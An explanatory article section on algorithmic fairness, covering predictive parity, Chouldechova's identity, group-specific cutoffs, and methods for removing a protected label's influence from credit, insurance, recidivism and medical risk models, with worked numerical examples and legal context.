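Test fairness compares people with exactly the same score, but predictive parity lumps together everyone above the cutoff. If scores are calibrated within groups, a group's PPV is the average score among its members who are above the cutoff:

PPVₐ = Σ s · P(S = s | S ≥ c, A = a), summed over the scores s ≥ c.

This average depends on how many people have each score. Suppose that a more detailed criminal record allows three scores, each equal to the true risk in both groups:

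| Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 600 | 250 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 250 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 500 |

With a cutoff of 0.4, the court rates 400 people in group A as high risk, and 180 of them reoffend, so the PPV is 45%. In group B, it rates 750 people as high risk, and 400 reoffend, so the PPV is 53.3%. The scores are calibrated within groups, and they are insensitive to the label because they depend only on the record. Predictive parity still fails because a larger share of the high-risk people in group B score far above the cutoff.

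Economists call this problem **infra-marginality**. An average over everyone above a cutoff reveals little about how a decision-maker treats people close to it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same objection to comparing detention rates and false positive rates, which can differ between groups even when the same cutoff applies to everyone.

If the court raises the cutoff to 0.6, the PPV is 60% in both groups, because only one score is left above it. For the same reason, Chouldechova notes, a calibrated score with only two values satisfies predictive parity. In the 2016 version of the paper, Chouldechova made the broader claim that test fairness makes PPV equal at a cutoff, and described this as easily verified. The 2017 version corrects the claim.

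Predictive parity does not guarantee test fairness either, since errors at different scores can cancel in the average. Verma and Rubin report results for all these criteria from one model of the German Credit data, the same model that failed when they changed applicants' sex. Of the married or divorced applicants the model classed as good risks, 73% of the men and 74% of the women actually were good risks. Verma and Rubin count this as satisfying predictive parity, but they count test fairness as only partly satisfied.

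### Chouldechova's identity

The COMPAS dispute was about how PPV relates to error rates. The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who get a positive decision, and the **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who get a negative one. Let p be a group's **base rate**, the share of its members who have the outcome. As shares of the whole group, the correct positive decisions are p(1 − FNR) and the wrong ones are (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of wrong to correct positive decisions is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

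(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) mentions an exception for a classifier with no false positives, whose PPV is 1 and for which both sides of the identity relating these quantities are zero.

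In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With defendants who scored above 4 counted as high risk, Chouldechova found these error rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

White defendants' PPV was 59.1%. Holding black defendants' PPV at that level and lowering their false positive rate to match white defendants' would raise their false negative rate to about 70%, so the tool would miss most of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity is preferable in at least some cases.

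The identity concerns decisions at one cutoff. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a separate result about scores, which involves three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and the average score among people who don't have it must also be the same in both groups. All three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the outcome is perfectly predictable.

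Neither result rules out equal error rates from calibrated scores. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) derives the conditions under which calibrated scores give equal error rates with one cutoff for everyone, and reports a method that achieves this on COMPAS. If error rates are equal and base rates differ, the PPVs have to differ too, but test fairness does not require equal PPVs.

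#### Where prediction consistency fits in

A tester can calculate every term in the identity from people's groups, decisions and outcomes. None of the terms describes what would happen to a decision if a person's group label changed, so the identity does not imply that prediction consistency conflicts with predictive parity or equal error rates.

The earlier case that passes all three tests has both prediction consistency and predictive parity. If half of group A and 80% of group B have a record, the base rates are 40% in A and 46% in B. The PPV is 50% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 42% in A and 74% in B.

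A medical test can produce the opposite combination. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B have a disease. In both groups, the test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive test | 160 | 400 |
| Healthy, positive test | 160 | 100 |
| Share ill after a positive test | 50% | 80% |
| Ill, negative test | 40 | 100 |
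| Healthy, negative test | 640 | 400 |
| Share ill after a negative test | 5.9% | 20% |

A doctor who treats everyone with a positive test makes the same decision under either label. The error rates are equal, but the PPVs are 50% and 80%. A second doctor could use the true risks in the table as scores and treat anyone with a score of at least 0.4. This doctor would treat the same people, so the decisions would still be consistent. The scores are calibrated within groups, but they are not consistent, because changing the label moves them by 0.30 after a positive test and 0.14 after a negative one.

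*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses the name **label shift** for populations like this one, where "label" means the outcome. The groups have different base rates, but among people with the same outcome, the other entries have the same distribution in each group. Any blind model then has equal error rates across groups, whether or not it predicts well. In another of the paper's simple cases, **covariate shift**, the distribution of records differs between groups, but people with the same record have the same risk. The best blind score is then test-fair, but its error rates generally differ between groups.

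Insensitivity to the group label therefore tends to go with equal error rates in some populations and with test fairness in others. Pfohl and colleagues list six patterns of difference between groups, and covariate shift is the only one that guarantees test fairness for the best score that doesn't use the label. A developer who removes the label and expects test fairness is assuming covariate shift, and can check that assumption by comparing outcomes across groups for people with similar records.

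### Cutoffs that differ between groups

A common way to equalise a group measure is to keep the scores and give each group its own cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this is the best method for some measures. They value a decision rule by the violent crime it prevents minus the cost of detaining people. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is a single cutoff. If the rule must detain the same share of each group, or have the same false positive rate in each, the best rule is a separate cutoff for each group. For example, a court might detain black defendants with a risk of at least 0.2 and white defendants with a risk of at least 0.1. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves a similar result for the most accurate classifier that satisfies statistical parity.

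With a blind score, changing the label would then flip the decision for everyone whose risk is between 0.1 and 0.2, and a tester who examined only the scores would miss these changes.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward data to compare a single cutoff with equal detention rates, with 30% of defendants detained in each case. A single cutoff detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalising the detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of those detained would be people whom the single cutoff releases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard a single cutoff as one important kind of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard. Chouldechova gives more weight to the people whom a court punishes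 wrongly, and suggests separate cutoffs to balance the error rates.

Equalising PPV can have the same effect on prediction consistency. In the example with three scores, a cutoff of 0.4 gave PPVs of 45% in group A and 53.3% in group B. Lowering group B's cutoff to 0.2 reduces its PPV to 45%, because the court then rates all 1,000 people in the group high risk, and 450 of them reoffend. This achieves predictive parity, but people with a score of 0.20 are now rated high risk in group B and low risk in group A. Changing the group label would flip the decisions for 850 of the 2,000 people. The single cutoff of 0.6 also achieves predictive parity, and changing the label then flips no decisions, but everyone with a score of 0.40 is rated low risk, including those who reoffend.

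Zeng and colleagues prove that the most accurate rule with predictive parity uses group-specific cutoffs if, in every group, the positive predictive value (PPV) of the best unconstrained rule is at least as high as the highest base rate in any group. When this condition fails, the most accurate rule with predictive parity may not use cutoffs. Suppose 80% of applicants in a small group would repay a loan, but only 70% of the applicants a lender approves from a large group would. Approving everyone in the small group gives a PPV of 80%, and no cutoff gives a lower one. To equalize the PPVs without refusing many good borrowers in the large group, the lender has to approve weaker applicants from the small group while rejecting stronger ones from that same group. Zeng and colleagues recommend using a different fairness measure in such cases.

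Equalising both error rates may take more than one cutoff per group. The standard method sets two cutoffs for each group and decides at random for people who score between them. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, illustrate this with American credit scores. Some white applicants get a 50% chance of a loan and some black applicants get a 97.2% chance, and in each case no one in the other group gets the same chance. They call this a form of unfairness and replace the sudden changes in probability at the cutoffs with smooth curves. But they keep separate cutoffs for each group, and they assume that people with different group labels can't count as similar, whereas prediction consistency assumes they can.

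Separate cutoffs can make decisions more consistent when the score also depends on the label. In the first worked example, the label-using model with a single cutoff of 0.4 gave half of the defendants a different decision when their label changed. If the court raises the cutoff for group B to 0.6, it rates people high risk exactly when they have a prior record, whatever their group. Everyone still has a score gap of 0.20, but the different cutoffs cancel it, so no decision flips. The court also rates half of each group high risk, although the PPVs are 40% and 60%. A tester checking decisions therefore has to change the label both in the record that the model scores and in the rule that picks the cutoff.

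## Making a model insensitive to the group label, and the cost

The quickest way to make a model pass the label test is to delete the group label from its inputs. Developers can also train with the label and average out its effect afterwards, or train on altered records. These methods all narrow score gaps, but they differ in how they affect proxies and how far they move scores from people's actual risk.

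### Deleting the label

Take the town from the earlier example, with 1,000 loan applicants in each group. Nine in ten members of group A live in the north, and nine in ten members of group B live in the south. Suppose a lender predicts default, and a person's true risk is

0.10 + 0.02 × South + 0.10 × B,

where South is 1 for people who live in the south and B is 1 for members of group B. Belonging to B adds ten percentage points to the risk, and living in the south adds only two.

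The lender deletes the label and fits the regression again. One in ten northerners belongs to B, so the northern default rate is 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.11. In the south, where nine in ten people belong to B, it is 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.21. The new model is therefore

0.11 + 0.10 × South.

The weight on the postcode has grown from 0.02 to 0.10 because the postcode now also stands in for the missing label. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the full model is w₀ + w₁x + w₂a, and c is the slope from a regression of a on x, deleting a changes the weight on x from w₁ to

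w₁ + c·w₂.

Here c is 0.8, the difference between B's share of the south and its share of the north. The weight on x stays the same only if the label has no effect of its own or x provides no information about the label.

Deleting the label narrows the difference between the groups' average scores. With the label, the average is 10.2% in A and 21.8% in B, and the label directly accounts for 10 of the 11.6 points between them. Without it, the averages are 12% and 20%, so 6.4 of those 10 points remain. The share that remains, 64%, is the squared correlation between label and postcode. With many inputs, this share is the R² of a regression that predicts the label from all the others. If the other inputs nearly identify a person's group, deleting the label changes almost nothing.

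*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course notes for Stanford's MS&E 125, includes a simulation in which the blind model loses both the group label and the input for repayment ability, so it has to use the proxy in place of both. The gap between the two groups' average scores widens from 10.5 to 14.7 points. If the model had kept repayment ability, the R² rule implies that the gap would be roughly four points.

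The blind score is the most accurate a lender can compute without the label, and it matches the default rate in each half of the town. Its errors fall mostly on people who live among the other group. Members of A in the south get a score of 0.21 when their risk is 0.12, and members of B in the north get 0.11 when their risk is 0.20.

### Averaging over the label

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that eliminates proxy effects without banning the inputs that act as proxies. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed essentially the same procedure for insurers. It has three steps:

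1. Train the model on everything, including the group label.
2. Score each person's record under every label.
3. Average these scores, using the same weights for everyone, such as each group's share of the population.

The first step matters because a model that has the label can assign the label's effect to the label, which leaves the postcode with only its own effect. The averaged score is

h(x) = Σₐ P(a) s(x, a).

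A blind model's score is also an average of this kind, but it uses the weights P(a | x) instead of P(a), so it gives more weight to group B's risk when a person lives where B is common. With the fixed weights P(a), the score can't use the postcode as evidence of group. In the town, where each group is half the population, the averaged score is 0.15 + 0.02 × South, so the postcode keeps its original coefficient of 0.02.

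| | A, north | A, south | B, north | B, south | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Label deleted | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.030 |
| Label averaged out | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.050 |

Both remedies bring the score gap to zero, but averaging loses more accuracy. It overstates everyone's risk in A by five points and understates everyone's risk in B by the same amount. The averaged score isn't calibrated for the town as a whole either, since northerners score 15% but only 11% of them default. A lender who wants scores to match default rates in each postcode has to let the postcode act as a proxy for the group.

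The two scores are equal when group adds nothing to the prediction once x is known, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes. They are also equal if x is independent of group and the weights are the population shares.

#### An insurance example

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data in which women claim more often than men, and 85% of smokers are women. The table shows claims per unit of cover:

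| | Women | Men | Sex deleted | Sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |
| Difference | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.016 |

If the insurer ignores sex, it charges smokers for 0.053 more claims than non-smokers. That is about twice the effect of smoking among women and seven times the effect among men. Most of the surcharge arises because most smokers are women. With averaging, the surcharge falls to 0.016, between the effects for the two sexes.

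If women smoked less than men, deletion would instead make the smoking surcharge too low, because men's lower claims would hide part of the effect of smoking. Averaging would then raise the surcharge.

Averaging also changes the total that the insurer collects. The averaged prices are enough to pay for 110.77 claims, but the policyholders made 112. Lindholm and colleagues close the shortfall by raising the weight on women's prices from 44.8%, women's share of the cover, to 48.3%. Women cause 53.6% of the claims but would pay 47.8% of the total if the insurer deleted the sex variable and 45.7% if it averaged with the original weights, so men subsidise women under either method.

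An averaged price always lies between the prices for the separate groups. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) describes an alternative that reweights the probabilities separately for each value of x. In its example, the premium for the riskiest policyholders is higher than the accurate price for men, the costlier group.

#### What averaging requires

Averaging needs the label in the training data, but not when the model scores a new applicant. Insurers often can't collect ethnicity for every customer. To address this, *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a neural network that takes only x as input and produces a price for each label. The network also predicts missing labels, so it can learn from all the policies even when only some include the label. On artificial data with many labels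 missing, it greatly outperformed a network trained only on the complete records.

The method also needs a meaningful score under every label, which raises the same problem as the male nurse example. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a customer with a degree from a girls' college. No man has that entry, so the insurer can't estimate from the data what a man with it would cost. The insurer could put all the weight on the prices for women, but that fails for a customer with a degree from a boys' college. The insurer must then drop the education entry or assume, without being able to check, that sex has the same effect whatever the college.

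If a model has separate weights for "male" and the linked value "wife", averaging over sex alone leaves the weight on "wife" in place. To remove the effect of both, the developer has to average over consistent pairs, such as a female wife and a male husband.

### Adding altered copies to the training data

Another remedy is to add a copy of every training record, changing the group label but keeping the outcome, and then train as usual. In the enlarged data, people with the same x have the same outcomes under every label, so the label no longer helps to predict the outcome.

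Adding these copies has the same effect on proxies as deleting the label. In the town, every southerner now appears once as a member of A and once as a member of B, and 21% of both versions default. A regression on these data gives the label a weight of zero and the postcode a weight of 0.10, because the copies remove the link between the label and the outcome but not the link between the postcode and the outcome.

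Altered copies are more useful where there is no single field to delete, as in text and photographs, or where the developer wants to change linked fields as well. They don't guarantee consistency. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, adding edited photographs only about halved the flip rate for hair colour. The method also assumes that the correct outcome stays the same when the group changes. If swapping a group's name removes the insult from a comment, a copy still marked "toxic" would teach the model something false.

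### Penalising the worst changes

A developer can penalise the difference in predictions directly, instead of adding copies and hoping that the model learns to ignore the group label. Counterfactual logit pairing, Garg and colleagues' method for text, replaces an identity word in a comment with a random alternative and adds a penalty for the difference between the model's log-odds for the two versions.

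SenSR and SenSeI search for the most damaging change instead of picking one at random. Both begin with a set of **sensitive directions**, ways in which a record can change without the person counting as different. For the Adult data, Yurochkin and colleagues used the three that the projection method removes: gender, race and a combination of other entries that predicts gender. They found that combination by training a logistic regression to guess each person's gender. SenSR then repeats four steps:

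1. Take a small batch of training records.
2. For each record x with outcome y, search for the altered record x′ that maximises ℓ(s(x′), y) − λ·d(x, x′)². Here ℓ is the loss and d is a distance that ignores movement in the sensitive directions.
3. Raise λ if the altered records have moved too far on average, and lower it if they have room to move further.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered records.

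The model therefore trains on the versions of people on which it currently performs worst. Because the search can change entries that predict gender, the method also discourages the model from using them as proxies. Yurochkin and colleagues did not list "husband" and "wife" as sensitive directions, but SenSR still made predictions more stable when those words changed.

SenSR mixes fairness with accuracy, since its loss compares every altered record with the original outcome. Yurochkin and Sun separate the two in SenSeI, which minimises

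L + ρR.

L is the ordinary loss on unaltered records. R is the largest average difference between the outputs for original and altered records that the search can find within a limit on distance. The developer chooses ρ, and a higher value makes the model more consistent but reduces its accuracy more. R doesn't involve outcomes, so a model that gives everyone the same score has an R of zero.

Yurochkin and Sun compared the methods on detecting toxic comments and on predicting occupations from biographies. These are averages over ten runs:

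| Training method | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: prediction consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: prediction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |

On comments, SenSeI raised consistency by 15 points and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. On biographies, it raised consistency with no measurable loss of accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender can keep a model from relying on chance associations between gender and occupation. Accuracy fell more on Adult, where a strong SenSeI penalty cut balanced accuracy from 82.9% to 76.8%. The ranking of the three fairness methods on comments is uncertain, because each one's consistency varied by four or five points between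 runs.

Treating proxies as sensitive directions can remove legitimate information. If the lender in the town counted the postcode as a sensitive direction and set ρ very high, the model would give everyone the same score. The best single score is 0.16. Using it ignores the postcode's real two-point effect and gives a typical error of 0.058, the largest of any remedy here. The loss is usually smaller with hundreds of inputs, because the method suppresses only a few combinations of them.

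Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, let the developer decide which inputs to treat in this way. Their example is a loan model built from a bank's account histories, an employer's income records and a credit bureau's risk indicators, which the three will not share. Their method sorts inputs into those that stay fixed when the protected attribute changes, those that may change with it, and proxies that must not carry its influence. It then penalizes the model if its prediction changes when the attribute does. In tests on credit, health and criminal justice data, the method cut flip rates by up to 98% relative to other methods, while accuracy held steady or improved. A statistical screen suggests which inputs respond to the attribute, but people still have to decide which of those are acceptable.

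Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove that some of this cost is unavoidable. They study how similar an insurer's price classes can be in their mix of protected groups. Up to a threshold, an insurer can make the classes more alike and still charge everyone a price that matches their risk. Beyond that threshold, some prices must differ from risk. In the town, all four combinations of group and postcode have different risks, so exact pricing needs four classes, each containing members of only one group, and merging classes across groups makes some prices wrong.

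### What happens when a medical model leaves out race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tested how deletion affects predictions of whether cancer will return after surgery. Doctors can use such predictions to decide how closely to monitor a patient. The study covered 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health care organisation, who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

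One model left out race and ethnicity. Another included them and allowed their effect to vary with the stage of the cancer. Khor and colleagues tested each model on patients it had not been trained on, and counted a predicted risk above 5% as high:

| | Recurrences missed, without and with race | False alarms, without and with race | Net benefit, without and with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1%, 7.9% | 69.1%, 64.1% | 62.7%, 60.4% |
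| Black | 8.3%, 7.0% | 65.0%, 74.9% | 72.5%, 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0%, 9.2% | 70.0%, 75.7% | 65.2%, 66.2% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0%, 1.6% | 64.4%, 81.9% | 65.7%, 67.5% |

False alarms are the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model rated high risk. Net benefit weighs the recurrences a model correctly identifies against its false alarms, expressed as a percentage of the best achievable result.

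Including race raised the predicted risks of minority patients, so the model missed fewer of their recurrences but gave more false alarms. It also improved calibration for Black patients, whose calibration slope, ideally 1, was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it. A slope of 1.51 means predictions were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving out race may lead to worse care for minority patients.

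The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Including race lowered both the net benefit for Black patients and the model's ability to rank them by risk. It also widened the largest gap in false alarm rates between groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. The groups are also small. About 60 Asian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the fall from 10.0% to 1.6% represents about five people. Closely monitoring every Hispanic patient would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than with either model.

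Models trained separately on each group ranked that group's patients less accurately than the race-blind model did, probably because each had too few patients to learn from.

A larger study shows one way deletion can cause harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) used data on 77,836 adults from twelve southern American states to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Having relatives with the disease normally means a higher risk. But Black participants more often didn't know their family history, and fewer reported a relative with the disease even though their own cancer rates were higher. A reported family history raised white participants' odds of cancer by 74% after controlling for age, but made no difference to Black participants' odds.

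A race-blind model must give family history the same weight for everyone, so the lack of a reported case lowers predicted risk equally in both groups. The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. The model that included race was better calibrated for both groups. If a screening programme invited the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black people would make up 66.1% of those invited under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the model that included race. They made up 69.1% of all participants.

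Adding race barely changed how well the models ranked people. The chance that a model ranked someone who developed cancer above someone who didn't rose from 60.6% to 61.3%. The benefit came mainly from correcting each group's predicted risk. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help elsewhere, for example if the recorded outcomes are biased.

### The dispute over using the label

Critics of using the label often start from cases such as the National Football League's 2015 concussion settlement, which Starr (2023) describes. It covered more than 20,000 former players and required claimants to take cognitive tests, which were scored against the normal range for each player's race. Black players' average scores were lower, so a result that counted as impairment in a white player could count as normal in a Black player. Black players therefore needed a more serious impairment to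 qualify.

Here, using the group label turned a disadvantage that may have had social causes into a reason to pay people less. Khor and colleagues report a related concern in medicine, that including race in a model makes a social category look biological and means judging patients by their group's average.

The categories are also crude. Khor and colleagues' race data came partly from patients' preferred language and birth certificates, and they left out people recorded as multiracial or "other" because there were too few. Zink and colleagues counted anyone who ticked "Black" as Black, even if they also ticked other boxes. A model that uses such a label applies the same adjustment to people with very different lives.

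Defenders of using the label reply that every prediction judges people by groups. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, point out that nobody can measure an individual's risk the way a doctor measures blood pressure. A model can only estimate it from what happened to other people with similar records, and deleting the label changes which people count as similar. This is a good answer to the claim that a blind model treats people purely as individuals, but it doesn't address the claim that race and sex are worse grounds for judgement than age or income because of how societies have used them.

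The case for keeping the label is strongest when deleting it hurts the group that the rule is meant to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this argument about recidivism, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Suppose that 30% of men and 15% of women with a certain record reoffend, and one in five people with that record is a woman. A sex-blind model gives them all a score of 27%. A judge who detains anyone above 25% would detain women whose actual risk is 15%. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* calls it manifestly unfair to predict similar rates of reoffending for women and men if women's actual rate is much lower.

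Averaging would correct only part of the error, because any score that is the same for both sexes must be wrong for at least one of them. If half the defendants overall were women, everyone with this record would score 22.5%, and the judge would detain none of them. But that score would still be well above the women's risk, and it would understate the men's risk by more than the sex-blind score does.

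Paulus and Kent argue that whether to include race depends on the decision. They call a prediction **polar** if one end of the scale is always better for the person, as with a credit score or a recidivism score. The person and the decision-maker then have conflicting interests, and fairness between groups is a concern. In much of medicine, the doctor and the patient both want an accurate prediction so that they can weigh the benefits and harms of treatment. They say that including race in such cases improves decisions for every group if race has an important effect that the other inputs don't capture.

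That claim is reasonable in principle, but it assumes that the model estimates the effect of race well. In Khor and colleagues' study, patients and doctors had the same aim, and including race still lowered the net benefit for Black and white patients. Biased outcome data can also undermine the claim. Paulus and Kent note that affluent communities have inflated rates of diagnosis for some cancers because doctors there look for those cancers more often. A model trained on those diagnoses could direct more screening to people who already get plenty of it.

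#### Do people do better under their own label?

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) and Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) offer a way to test whether using a label benefits the people it describes. The tester checks whether each group does better when the model uses the group's own label than when it uses another. If ℓ measures the loss, the condition for group a is

E[ℓ(s(X, a), Y) | A = a] ≤ E[ℓ(s(X, a′), Y) | A = a]

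for every other label a′. The tester scores the same altered records as in a test of prediction consistency, but compares their accuracy instead of requiring them to match. The label-using model in the town passes, because its scores are exactly right under people's own labels and ten points out under the other. It fails prediction consistency for everyone.

Comparing each group's results with those of a model that omits the label is also useful. In Khor and colleagues' study, including race gave slightly higher net benefit for Hispanic patients and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but lower net benefit for Black and white patients. By that measure, a hospital that wanted the label to help every group could not justify using the model that includes race.

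The choice of measure matters most for polar decisions. If the football settlement is judged by how much it pays, a Black player with a borderline result gets more under the label "white", so the scoring fails the test. A defender could still argue that separate norms diagnose impairment more accurately. The two sides would then disagree about whether the lower average should count as normal, which the test can't settle.

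### Direct use of the label in law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars credit-scoring models from using protected attributes as inputs, according to Stanford MS&E 125. A lender therefore can't use sex in a credit score, even if doing so would make the score more accurate for women.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Insurance Pricing* that European Union law bars insurers from setting prices by sex, directly or indirectly. The rule comes from Council Directive 2004/113/EC, which originally let member states allow premiums to differ by sex. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exemption in the Test-Achats case. Many jurisdictions outside the EU still let insurers set prices by sex.

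Deleting the label stops the model from using it directly. Indirect discrimination is harder to define. In their paper on discrimination-free pricing, Lindholm and colleagues say it involves both inferring the protected attribute from other inputs and putting a protected group at a systematic disadvantage. EU law also allows some practices that serve a legitimate aim. Averaging prevents the inference, but it doesn't equalise what the groups pay, and it may be legally unnecessary if no group is at a disadvantage.

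Averaging is also awkward for the developer, because the method must use the label in training to keep it from influencing the final score. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest that the law could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-protected inputs, which is what averaging tries to do. Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their method meets the legal definition of discrimination in any particular country. Before relying on the method, a lender or insurer would need to establish that it may collect the label and train on it.
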